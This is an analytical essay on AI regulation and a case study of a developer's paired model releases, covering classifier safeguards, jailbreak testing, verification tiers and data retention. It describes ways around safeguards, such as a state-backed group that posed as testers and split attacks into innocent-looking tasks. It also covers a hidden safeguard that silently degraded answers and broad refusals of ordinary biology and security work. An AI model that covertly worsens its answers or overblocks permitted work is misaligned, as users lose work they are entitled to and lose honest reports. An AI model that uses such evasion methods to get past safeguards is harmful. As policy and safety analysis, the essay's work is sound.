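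Since 1996 the EPA has also had to add up people's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home. Officials call the limit on this total exposure a "risk cup". Each approved use fills part of the cup, and the agency can't approve another once it is full. In 2000 the EPA and manufacturers agreed to end nearly all household uses of the insecticide chlorpyrifos and to restrict its use on a few crops, including apples. Most other farm uses continued.

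The risk cup fills a gap in the fourth view. If a health regulator looks only at hospitals and a financial regulator only at banks, each may find the risk acceptable while nobody notices that the total is too high. The model in the invented example causes 900 units of harm per million sessions. If a regulator set its cup at 700, ending security use by unverified people would remove 360 units and leave 540, so the other uses could continue at 160 units below the limit.

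The comparison fails in two respects. The EPA adds up one person's exposure to chemicals that harm the body in the same way, whereas a model's harms affect different people and have no common scale. The EPA can also end a use by changing a label and taking the household version off the shelves. A developer doesn't have separate weights for each use, so it can end a use only if its safeguards can detect it. Enforcement is also harder, because nobody can reliably tell which model wrote a phishing email, although an inspector can test lettuce for a banned pesticide.

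Neither precedent supports regulating uses instead of the product. A company can't sell a new drug or pesticide until an agency has reviewed the substance, and the agency can reject every use. A government that copied either system would approve a model before release and then approve its uses one by one. That would burden developers much more than most supporters of the fourth view have in mind.

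### When the user is a criminal

The view is weakest for users whom no regulator supervises. A gang that uses a general model to break into a hospital's network will not register as the provider of a high-risk system. In the invented example, unverified security users cause 360 of the 900 units of harm. If three-quarters of the medical sessions also take place in ordinary chat, they add 120 units, and consumer chat itself adds its usual 60. Regulators of hospitals, banks and other businesses would then have no authority over the uses that cause 540 units, or 60% of the total.

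The two halves of this case mainly address different risks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context is mostly about misuse, but regulation by intended use works best against errors, where the user is an identifiable organization with something to lose, such as a hospital or bank.

Courts can punish criminals and make careless companies pay, but the threat deters only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. A gang may be anonymous or abroad, and compensation cannot undo a pandemic. Harm could also occur before a product reaches any customer. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticizes many proposed rules for ignoring the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports this point. The AI agents responsible were taking a test for their developer, and no business had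 put them to a use that a regulator could have approved or refused.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that dividing up liability for misuse is "extremely messy" and that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on everyone else. They reply that misuse usually takes several steps and that society can act at each one. A phishing attack succeeds only if the email gets past a scanner, the browser lets the reader open the page, the stolen password works and the bank misses the theft. If each of these four defences stops half the attempts that reach it, only one in 16 succeeds. Someone trying to make a biological weapon likewise needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and governments can regulate their suppliers.

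Police and developers can also look for misuse after it happens. Judging a single request is hard, but an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from the same account and compare them with an actual attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore require any company that hosts an open or closed model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would give regulators a company to supervise even when the user is a criminal. The requirement would not cover someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

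How well this reply works depends on how capable the model is. In the phishing example, a better model could help the criminal with every step. If each defence stopped only a quarter of the attempts instead of half, almost a third of the attacks would succeed, about five times as many as before. Better models can strengthen the defences too, but only after the defenders install the improvements.

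When the essay appeared in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could cite their own finding that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was turning flaws into working attacks, and defenders with early access to it were finding flaws faster than they could fix them. Phishing scanners and blocklists had two decades to improve, but hospitals and water companies may have much less time to strengthen their defenses.

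Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to test models mainly for early warning, so that defenders can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in much this way. But the warning was useful only because Anthropic kept the model from the public while defenders worked. Supporters of regulating uses can accept such a delay, but someone must still judge the model itself to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need one.

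## Can safeguards tell safe from dangerous uses of the same model?

The benefits lost under the strictest-use rule and the success of tiered access both depend on whether a developer can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. A developer that can do this needs to block only the dangerous uses, instead of having to withhold the whole model or accept the danger.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are a good test because each Fable model has the same weights as a corresponding Mythos model, so any difference in what users get from the two comes from the safeguards. Anthropic released pairs in June, September and November 2026 and repeatedly changed what it blocked.

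### How the safeguards check a request

Anthropic screens for dangerous cybersecurity work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then added attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because widespread abuse would depend on them. The biology classifier learns from examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules for what to block and allow.

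When Fable's safeguards block a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead, and the app tells the user which one. At first this was always Claude Opus 4.8, but blocked biology questions now go to the newer Opus 5. Companies that build products on Fable get a refusal and a reason by default, and have to set up any fallback themselves. A patient using another company's health app could therefore get no answer to a question that Anthropic's own app would pass to Opus.

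The fallback limits what the safeguards can achieve. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently on its tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Fable therefore gives an attacker little that Opus doesn't, but an attacker can still do some harm with Opus. The blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests on a later version, Fable 5.1, came from the fallback model.

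### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Requests about computer security range from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous. A developer with a perfect classifier would block only the dangerous ones. Real classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic also knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra range of blocked requests the "safety margin".

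The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Many unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, it is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to distinguish:

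| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
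| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack, studying malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission, as the bank's security tester does. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic also monitors for patterns of misuse afterwards, as a layer of protection separate from these categories. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware or cheating in games, although other classifiers cover some of this.

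Anthropic acknowledges that in the high-risk category, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authority. A classifier that reads a request can't reliably detect either. Fable 5 would therefore refuse the bank's tester even if the classifier worked as intended.

This makes Anthropic's figures on false positives harder to interpret, because the company uses the term in two ways. Sometimes it means any harmless request that the system blocks, and sometimes it means only a block that the classifier was not intended to make. Under the narrower definition, the tester's blocked request is not a false positive, so Anthropic could reduce its false positives to zero without helping the people whose work the safeguards disrupt most.

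The boundary also depends on what other companies have released. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that widely available models can't find, but lets it find the rest because defenders benefit from knowing what to fix. This is a test of marginal risk, and it has the weakness described earlier. As rival models improve, Anthropic will allow more requests, even though an attacker could do the same things with the answers as before.

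### What the launch figures measured

At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic put fallbacks at under 5% of sessions. This is not a false-positive rate, because it includes sessions in which the classifier was right and averages over many people who never mention security or biology. In the invented example, verified security professionals account for 5,000 of every million sessions, so the classifiers could interrupt all of those sessions and add only half a percentage point to the overall fallback rate.

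Early reports suggest that some professionals fared much worse than the average. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on detecting attacks, responding to them and basic forensics. Anthropic's list, published a few weeks later, puts responding to attacks in the benign category. Lee is only one user, but the 5% figure is a poor guide to how often rerouting affects people who do this work all day.

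Anthropic also reported a test in which Fable tried to build exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), but only after 27 turns on average. Much of the work before the flag may have been preparation, since Anthropic says the classifiers prevented Fable from making progress on its hacking tests. Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, which a real attacker would make.

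Anthropic paid outsiders to test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful behaviour instead of one narrow task. Testers in the bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window.

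Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is less reassuring than it sounds. If testers found them at an average rate of one every 333 hours, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in that time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore barely consistent with a jailbreak that takes one person eight weeks of full-time work, or a team of ten less than a week. The calculation also assumes everyone is equally skilled. The institute's quick progress suggests that a small, expert group may matter much more than a large number of hours. Anthropic concedes that nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attacker first.

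Anthropic had to tighten the safeguards within three weeks of the launch, after researchers reported a way around them. The report also led to temporary American export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers again lost some of the model's abilities because of a security risk. According to paddo, users complained in July that Fable had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking company showed that the weights were unchanged and the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus.

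### Safeguards that users could not see

The launch version had another set of safeguards, which limited help with developing the most advanced AI, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic was worried that Fable would help other companies build equally dangerous models without adequate protections. Fable would answer these requests less well, without the user being told, rather than refuse them or pass them to Opus. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

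Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such abilities in one company slows scientific progress and harms humanity overall. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were commercial, to keep others from developing advanced models with Fable, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

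By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had given way and replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible fallback to Opus. The restriction stayed, but users could now see when it applied to them.

Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, because someone who can see each block can keep changing a request until it gets through. Anthropic gives the attacker this feedback in one of its own tests. But hiding a safeguard also makes false positives almost impossible to find. A chip designer who got a poor answer might conclude that the model was bad at chip design, or might trust the answer and build on it. Nobody affected by mistake would know to complain, so neither users nor outside researchers could have checked whether the 0.03% figure was right. With a visible fallback, the designer gets a somewhat worse answer but can choose to use another model.

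### How a limit on weapons research reached patients and students

Biology is the clearest example of how a limit set for one use can spread to others. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided this was no longer enough for Fable 5, partly because the model had become good at practical research.

In one exercise, teams of biologists used the underlying model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. Two of the general teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the missing specialist expertise. Such help is valuable for protecting crops but worrying if someone wants to spread a disease.

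The model also predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It did this better than AI systems built specifically for work with proteins, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Designing a treatment requires this skill, and designing a dangerous virus might too. Anthropic gives the similar example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the germ they want to stop.

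Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had no classifier that could precisely separate safe questions from dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the classifier improved. The company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a harmless question blocked by mistake would still be answered by a less capable model.

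People asking about their health or studying for an exam therefore came under a limit meant for weapons researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocks became a running joke. One user remarked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also described sessions stopping mid-task. Neither report identifies a patient who came to harm. In Anthropic's apps, Opus would still have answered the patient with the blood test results, so that patient's loss depends on how much worse Opus is at reading blood tests.

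On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks, in which Fable passes a question to Opus, fell by about 85%. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement in everyday questions about lab results and symptoms, in biology lessons and in clinical work. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

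If the new classifier catches as much dangerous work as the old one, the 85% figure means that at least 85 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. The other 15 were not all attempts to make weapons either. Most people who ask about virology or toxicology are presumably scientists, doctors or students, so only a tiny share of the original blocks can have stopped anyone dangerous.

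Anthropic may still have been right to launch with such a broad block. Someone weighing harms and benefits could accept thousands of slightly worse answers to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe, and people with no questions about biology got the model two months earlier than if Anthropic had waited for the August classifier. In effect, Anthropic applied the strictest-use rule to one subject instead of to the whole model. This gives up much less benefit than withholding the model, but everyone with an ordinary reason to ask about that subject gets worse answers.

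### Allowing the search for flaws but not exploits

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic changed which cybersecurity tasks the model could do. Fable could now look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write. It still could not write exploits or look for flaws in compiled programs, which is how most software reaches its users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

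This is a sensible way to guess who is asking, but it is far from perfect. Anyone, including criminals, can read open-source code, and some defenders need to check software whose source code they can't get. Finding a flaw is also the first step towards exploiting it, so Anthropic is relying on the remaining steps being hard enough without Fable's help.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but not every interruption is a false positive. Some interruptions disappeared because the classifier got better at recognising harmless work, and others because Anthropic started allowing work it used to block on purpose. Only the first change shows that the safeguards got better at telling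 safe uses from dangerous ones.

Some separate evidence suggests that the classifier did improve. Anthropic took a sample of security-related sessions from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 and resisted an automated attacker about as well. It still blocked more defensive work than Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 also missed some of the searches for flaws in compiled programs that Anthropic wanted it to catch.

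Comparing the two models' scores gives a more direct measure of what users lose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both have the same weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If that is right, the safeguards reduced the number of tasks Fable completed by about a twelfth. Counting fallbacks would miss this kind of loss, because some interruptions ruin a long task and others barely affect it. On a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened.

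Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, continued the trend. Anthropic's early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Fable still blocks penetration testing, exploits and most biology research. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

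Taken together, the updates suggest a large fall over five months. The table sets the number of blocks before the first reduction in each field at 100:

| Version | Biology blocks | Cybersecurity blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, before the reductions | 100 | 100 |
| Fable 5, after the August update | 15 | 100 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 | 16 |

These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the changes in different products and some of the fall in cybersecurity came from the change in policy. They also show only the relative fall in blocks, not the starting rate. A fall to 16% of the original level would leave 8% of harmless security sessions interrupted if the safeguards had originally interrupted half of them, but less than 1% if they had originally interrupted 5%. Outsiders would need to know how many harmless requests people made in each field, and how many of them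 the system blocked, to work out a false-positive rate.

The safeguards now seem to reduce performance on science tasks only slightly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is smaller than the margin of error Anthropic gave for this test in September. It can't be compared directly with the earlier 5.1-point gap, which came from a coding test, but it suggests that a developer can restrict dangerous subjects without making a model much worse at most other work.

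### What nobody knows about the leak rate

Evidence that the safeguards interrupt fewer harmless requests is useful only if they still catch the dangerous ones, because a developer could eliminate false positives by turning the classifier off.

The results for Fable 5.1 are encouraging. Its classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own collection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions its testers did produce a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the crucial steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, a security company, tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions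 and two of the dual-use ones.

Anthropic published most of this evidence, and it had hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. Governments have less reason to flatter the company, and their findings are mixed. The British institute made early progress towards a universal jailbreak, while researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed, according to Anthropic, that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both could be right, since an expert may still get past very strong safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks, which looks worse than most of Anthropic's results, but the companies used different attacks, so comparing these numbers doesn't show whose safeguards are stronger.

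Anthropic's wording has also changed, which makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones. In June the company reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. By September it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is a narrower claim. Under a draft scale Anthropic is developing with other companies, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A universal jailbreak that took months of expert work to find might not count as critical.

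The scale does correct a weakness of a simple leak rate, which treats every leak as equally harmful. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw found in widely used software and made public in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

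None of these tests measures the share of dangerous requests that get through in real use, which is the leak rate that matters for a release decision. The exploit test comes closest to giving a rate, with three misses in 410 attempts, or 0.7%. That is well below the break-even point in the invented example, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 52% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic may ban the account long before the hundredth. The risk from a persistent attacker therefore depends on both how well the classifier judges each request and how quickly the company notices a pattern.

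Anthropic can't easily measure leaks by reviewing its own traffic, because serious attempts to do harm are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a serious attempt and the safeguards miss 5% of them. Every million sessions would then include five leaks. Someone who read 100,000 random sessions would more likely than not find none, and might not recognise a leak if a skilled attacker had made the work look ordinary.

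Better privacy makes this even harder. Since September, eligible business customers have been exempt from the 30-day retention of Fable traffic. The system that will replace this exemption will keep the automated checks, but the records will stay on the customer's own servers, and the customer will do any human review by default. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic will have fewer chances to find out what its classifiers missed.

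A more practical approach would be for independent testers to attack the system themselves. Using ordinary accounts, and without warning the staff who run the safeguards, they could try to complete a fixed set of dangerous tasks over several weeks. The developer could then publish how many testers succeeded, how long they took and how many lost their accounts first. This wouldn't show how the safeguards perform against attackers more skilled than the testers, but it would test the whole system, including the monitoring. Repeating the test with each new version would show whether reducing false positives had let more dangerous uses through.

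## Can identity checks and usage policies keep people to permitted uses?

A developer can't use a classifier to determine whether someone who asks for an attack on a bank's login page works for the bank. To serve the bank's tester and refuse a criminal, the developer has to check whether users are who they say they are, whether their purpose is legitimate, and whether they keep to it once they have access. A user can pass one check and fail another. For example, an employee of a real security firm may want to rob a client, or a thief may steal an honest researcher's password.

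Current checks are fairly good at establishing who users are, at least when the users are organisations. They provide indirect evidence of how users intend to use the model, and they catch later misuse only where someone keeps records and has a reason to act on them.

### Usage policies as written tolerances

A usage policy expresses a developer's risk tolerances as rules instead of numbers. It bans some uses for everyone, allows others if a professional takes part or the public knows that AI is involved, and allows a few only by special arrangement. The table compares three companies' general rules at the end of 2025 and the exceptions they made for security work in 2026.

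| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Personal advice that needs a licence requires suitable involvement by a licensed professional | A business that gives consumers medical guidance must have a professional review it and must disclose the use of AI | Developers using the Gemini API may not use it in clinical practice or to give medical advice |
| Minors | Bans sexual content about minors, grooming, and promoting unhealthy dieting to them; ChatGPT is open from age 13 | Bans sexual content about minors; Claude is for adults, but other companies may build products for minors with extra safeguards | Bans child sexual abuse material; teenagers may use the Gemini app, but developers may not aim Gemini API products at under-18s |
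| Security work | Bans breaking into other people's systems; verified defenders get fewer refusals | Bans unauthorised attacks; verified professionals can do authorised testing | Bans malware and phishing; selected defenders get a version without cybersecurity safeguards |
| Weapons | Bans developing, obtaining or using weapons; national security work needs approval | Bans designing or making weapons; contracts can adjust some rules for governments | Bans help with terrorism and illegal activity; allows exceptions where public benefits substantially outweigh the harm |

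Practice can differ greatly from a written rule, as it does in medicine. When OpenAI revised its policy in October 2025, posts spread online claiming that ChatGPT would no longer discuss people's health. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, and people still ask it health questions, presumably with no doctor in the conversation. The rule makes most sense as a limit on businesses that sell medical advice, with ChatGPT's own answers counting as information. A patient who describes a symptom and gets a likely cause would struggle to tell that information from advice. The risk tolerance that applies in practice to consumer medical use therefore depends on how OpenAI trains the model, and hardly at all on the policy.

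Anthropic's rule is closer to a real safeguard, because a professional who reads an answer before the patient does can catch a mistake. But Anthropic can't see what happens to an answer after a customer's software receives it, so it has to trust the customer to arrange the review.

### How developers find and punish breaches

Developers use automated systems to detect breaches of their usage policies, and their staff investigate suspicious accounts. They may block an answer, or warn or ban the user. American companies also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. ChatGPT had gained many users and detection may have improved, so the rise doesn't show how much more abuse there was, or how much OpenAI missed.

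OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years, including some that ran scams and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic banned more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its transparency figures. A large number of bans could mean that enforcement is vigorous, or that the same people keep coming back under new names.

Fake accounts make the second explanation plausible. Anthropic describes "distillation", in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, as an industry that uses thousands of fake accounts. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a reviewer who looked at one account at a time might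 not have noticed anything odd. Distillation matters for a release decision because the copy can reach the public without the original's safeguards.

People can evade a usage policy by lying about their purpose, even without giving a false name. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and they had divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, but the group had already broken into a few of the organisations.

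Honest users also break the rules. When Fable 5 came out, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) predicted that the first document most security teams shared would be a list of prompts for getting around the model's fallbacks. Blocking legitimate work gives professionals a motive to look for jailbreaks, and their attempts make criminals' attempts harder to pick out. Developers therefore have a practical reason to offer professionals an approved route.

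### Anthropic's checks on security professionals

Anthropic's approved route used to offer a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains, it has had three levels, which also cover Mythos 5.1 and 5.2:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
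| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 |

An individual applying for Defense Access describes their work, must hold a physical government-issued ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is long enough to establish who an applicant is but leaves little time to check whether the description of the work is true.

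Applicants for Red Team Access must give better evidence of their purpose. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

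These checks make it likely that an applicant tests systems for a living, but they don't show that a system's owner has permitted a particular test. Anthropic relies on the customer's word for that.

Anthropic also looks at whom an applicant serves. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the risk that someone could compel it to share the model. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to another use. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government.

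Approval lifts only the cybersecurity safeguards, and only as far as the tier allows. Anthropic still prohibits everyone from destroying data on a large scale, knocking services offline, causing physical damage, committing extortion or interfering in elections. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule won't catch people who hide their intentions. The safeguards may still block work that a member's tier permits.

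By default, members may use the models only on their own organisation's systems. If the bank's tester works for an outside firm, that firm needs Red Team Access and then a second approval to serve clients. Its staff must operate the model and review the results, and the bank receives only the finished report. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. With these limits, Anthropic relies less on the honesty of people it has never checked.

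The invented example gives an idea of how accurate the checks must be. There, verified professionals caused 4 units of harm per thousand sessions and everyone else caused 24, so the verified tier reached its limit of 5 when impostors made up 5% of its use. Suppose 1,000 honest professionals and 200 criminals apply, and the developer admits 950 of the professionals. It can then afford to admit only 50 of the criminals, which means turning away three-quarters of them. If half of the criminals are willing to apply under their real names with a plausible story, 100 get in, and the average harm is

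(950 × 4 + 100 × 24) / 1,050 ≈ 5.9

The developer could still bring the tier within its limit by catching the criminals before they had used the model half as much as an honest member does. So a mediocre check of users' purposes can be good enough if monitoring is quick.

### Checks on biologists

Anthropic developed a separate Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. At first, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. By November, Anthropic was inviting life-science researchers to apply for the advanced capabilities of Mythos 5.2. Members get safeguards designed for professional research and development, and Anthropic leaves all other safeguards in place. Joining the security programme doesn't change the biology safeguards, so a drug company that also wants to test its own network's security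 by attacking it has to join both programmes.

OpenAI makes similar checks on biologists. Applicants to its *Trusted access for biology research* need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for select institutions with service agreements, OpenAI also considers their biosafety and security controls.

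Comparing a request with the institution's mission is a sensible test because much of the evidence is public. A vaccine institute has a more obvious reason than an advertising agency to ask about the shell of a virus. But the test can't reveal what an individual employee intends. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though the suspect died before any trial. A researcher in that position would have had a genuine identity, a respected employer and a suitable research purpose.

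### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

A developer needs a record of what approved users did to catch any who later do harm. Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has by default kept all prompts to and answers from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, so the change affected businesses with "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider discards the text after processing it.

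Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Attackers may also spread an espionage campaign over several accounts. A system that checks each message and then deletes it would miss both.

Nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

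Business customers objected that their negotiated contracts ruled out this data retention. Forrester pointed out that the rule overrode those contracts and offered no way to opt out. It also complained that Anthropic alone set the scope and sensitivity of the safeguards, with no real public governance. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

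This is too broad as a statement of European law, since the regulation allows companies to keep personal data for a limited time if they have a proper legal basis. But customers did face a practical difficulty. They told Anthropic that adding another company to the list of those holding their data meant notifying all their own clients and changing contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

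### Letting customers hold the records

Anthropic announced the replacement in September after consulting more than 100 customers. Businesses will be able to keep and review the records themselves and, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will search recent traffic for signs of hacking, work on biological weapons or stolen passwords, and send any alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that regulated firms will therefore have to find people to handle them.

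This should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose account has been hijacked wants to know, and its security team can judge better than Anthropic whether an employee's behaviour is odd. It works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the managers of a security firm were using Mythos to rob clients, for example, the warnings would go to the firm itself. The classifiers would still block some of the work as it happened, because the new arrangement doesn't change how the model behaves. Anthropic could also still withdraw access, but it would have less evidence to base that decision on.

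In late November 2026 the replacement was still not available. Thirty-day retention remained the default for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic let eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program keep an exemption if they already had one. Some of the organisations with the fewest cybersecurity safeguards can therefore use the model without leaving the records the rule was meant to provide. These may well be the customers Anthropic has most reason to trust, but the exemption makes it rely more on its original judgement about their purpose, which is the harder one to check.

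### Getting in without passing the checks

Some people gain access without going through verification. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed the model's location from how Anthropic had named other models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

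The group had reportedly kept to harmless tasks, partly to avoid attention, so a system that checks only for dangerous requests would probably have missed them. They also got in even though Anthropic had chosen every partner itself. Careful selection of customers is therefore not enough to protect a model if any supplier with a login has weak security.

Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to business customers. The thief gets the access that the customer was approved for, and the account looks legitimate until the activity on it changes.

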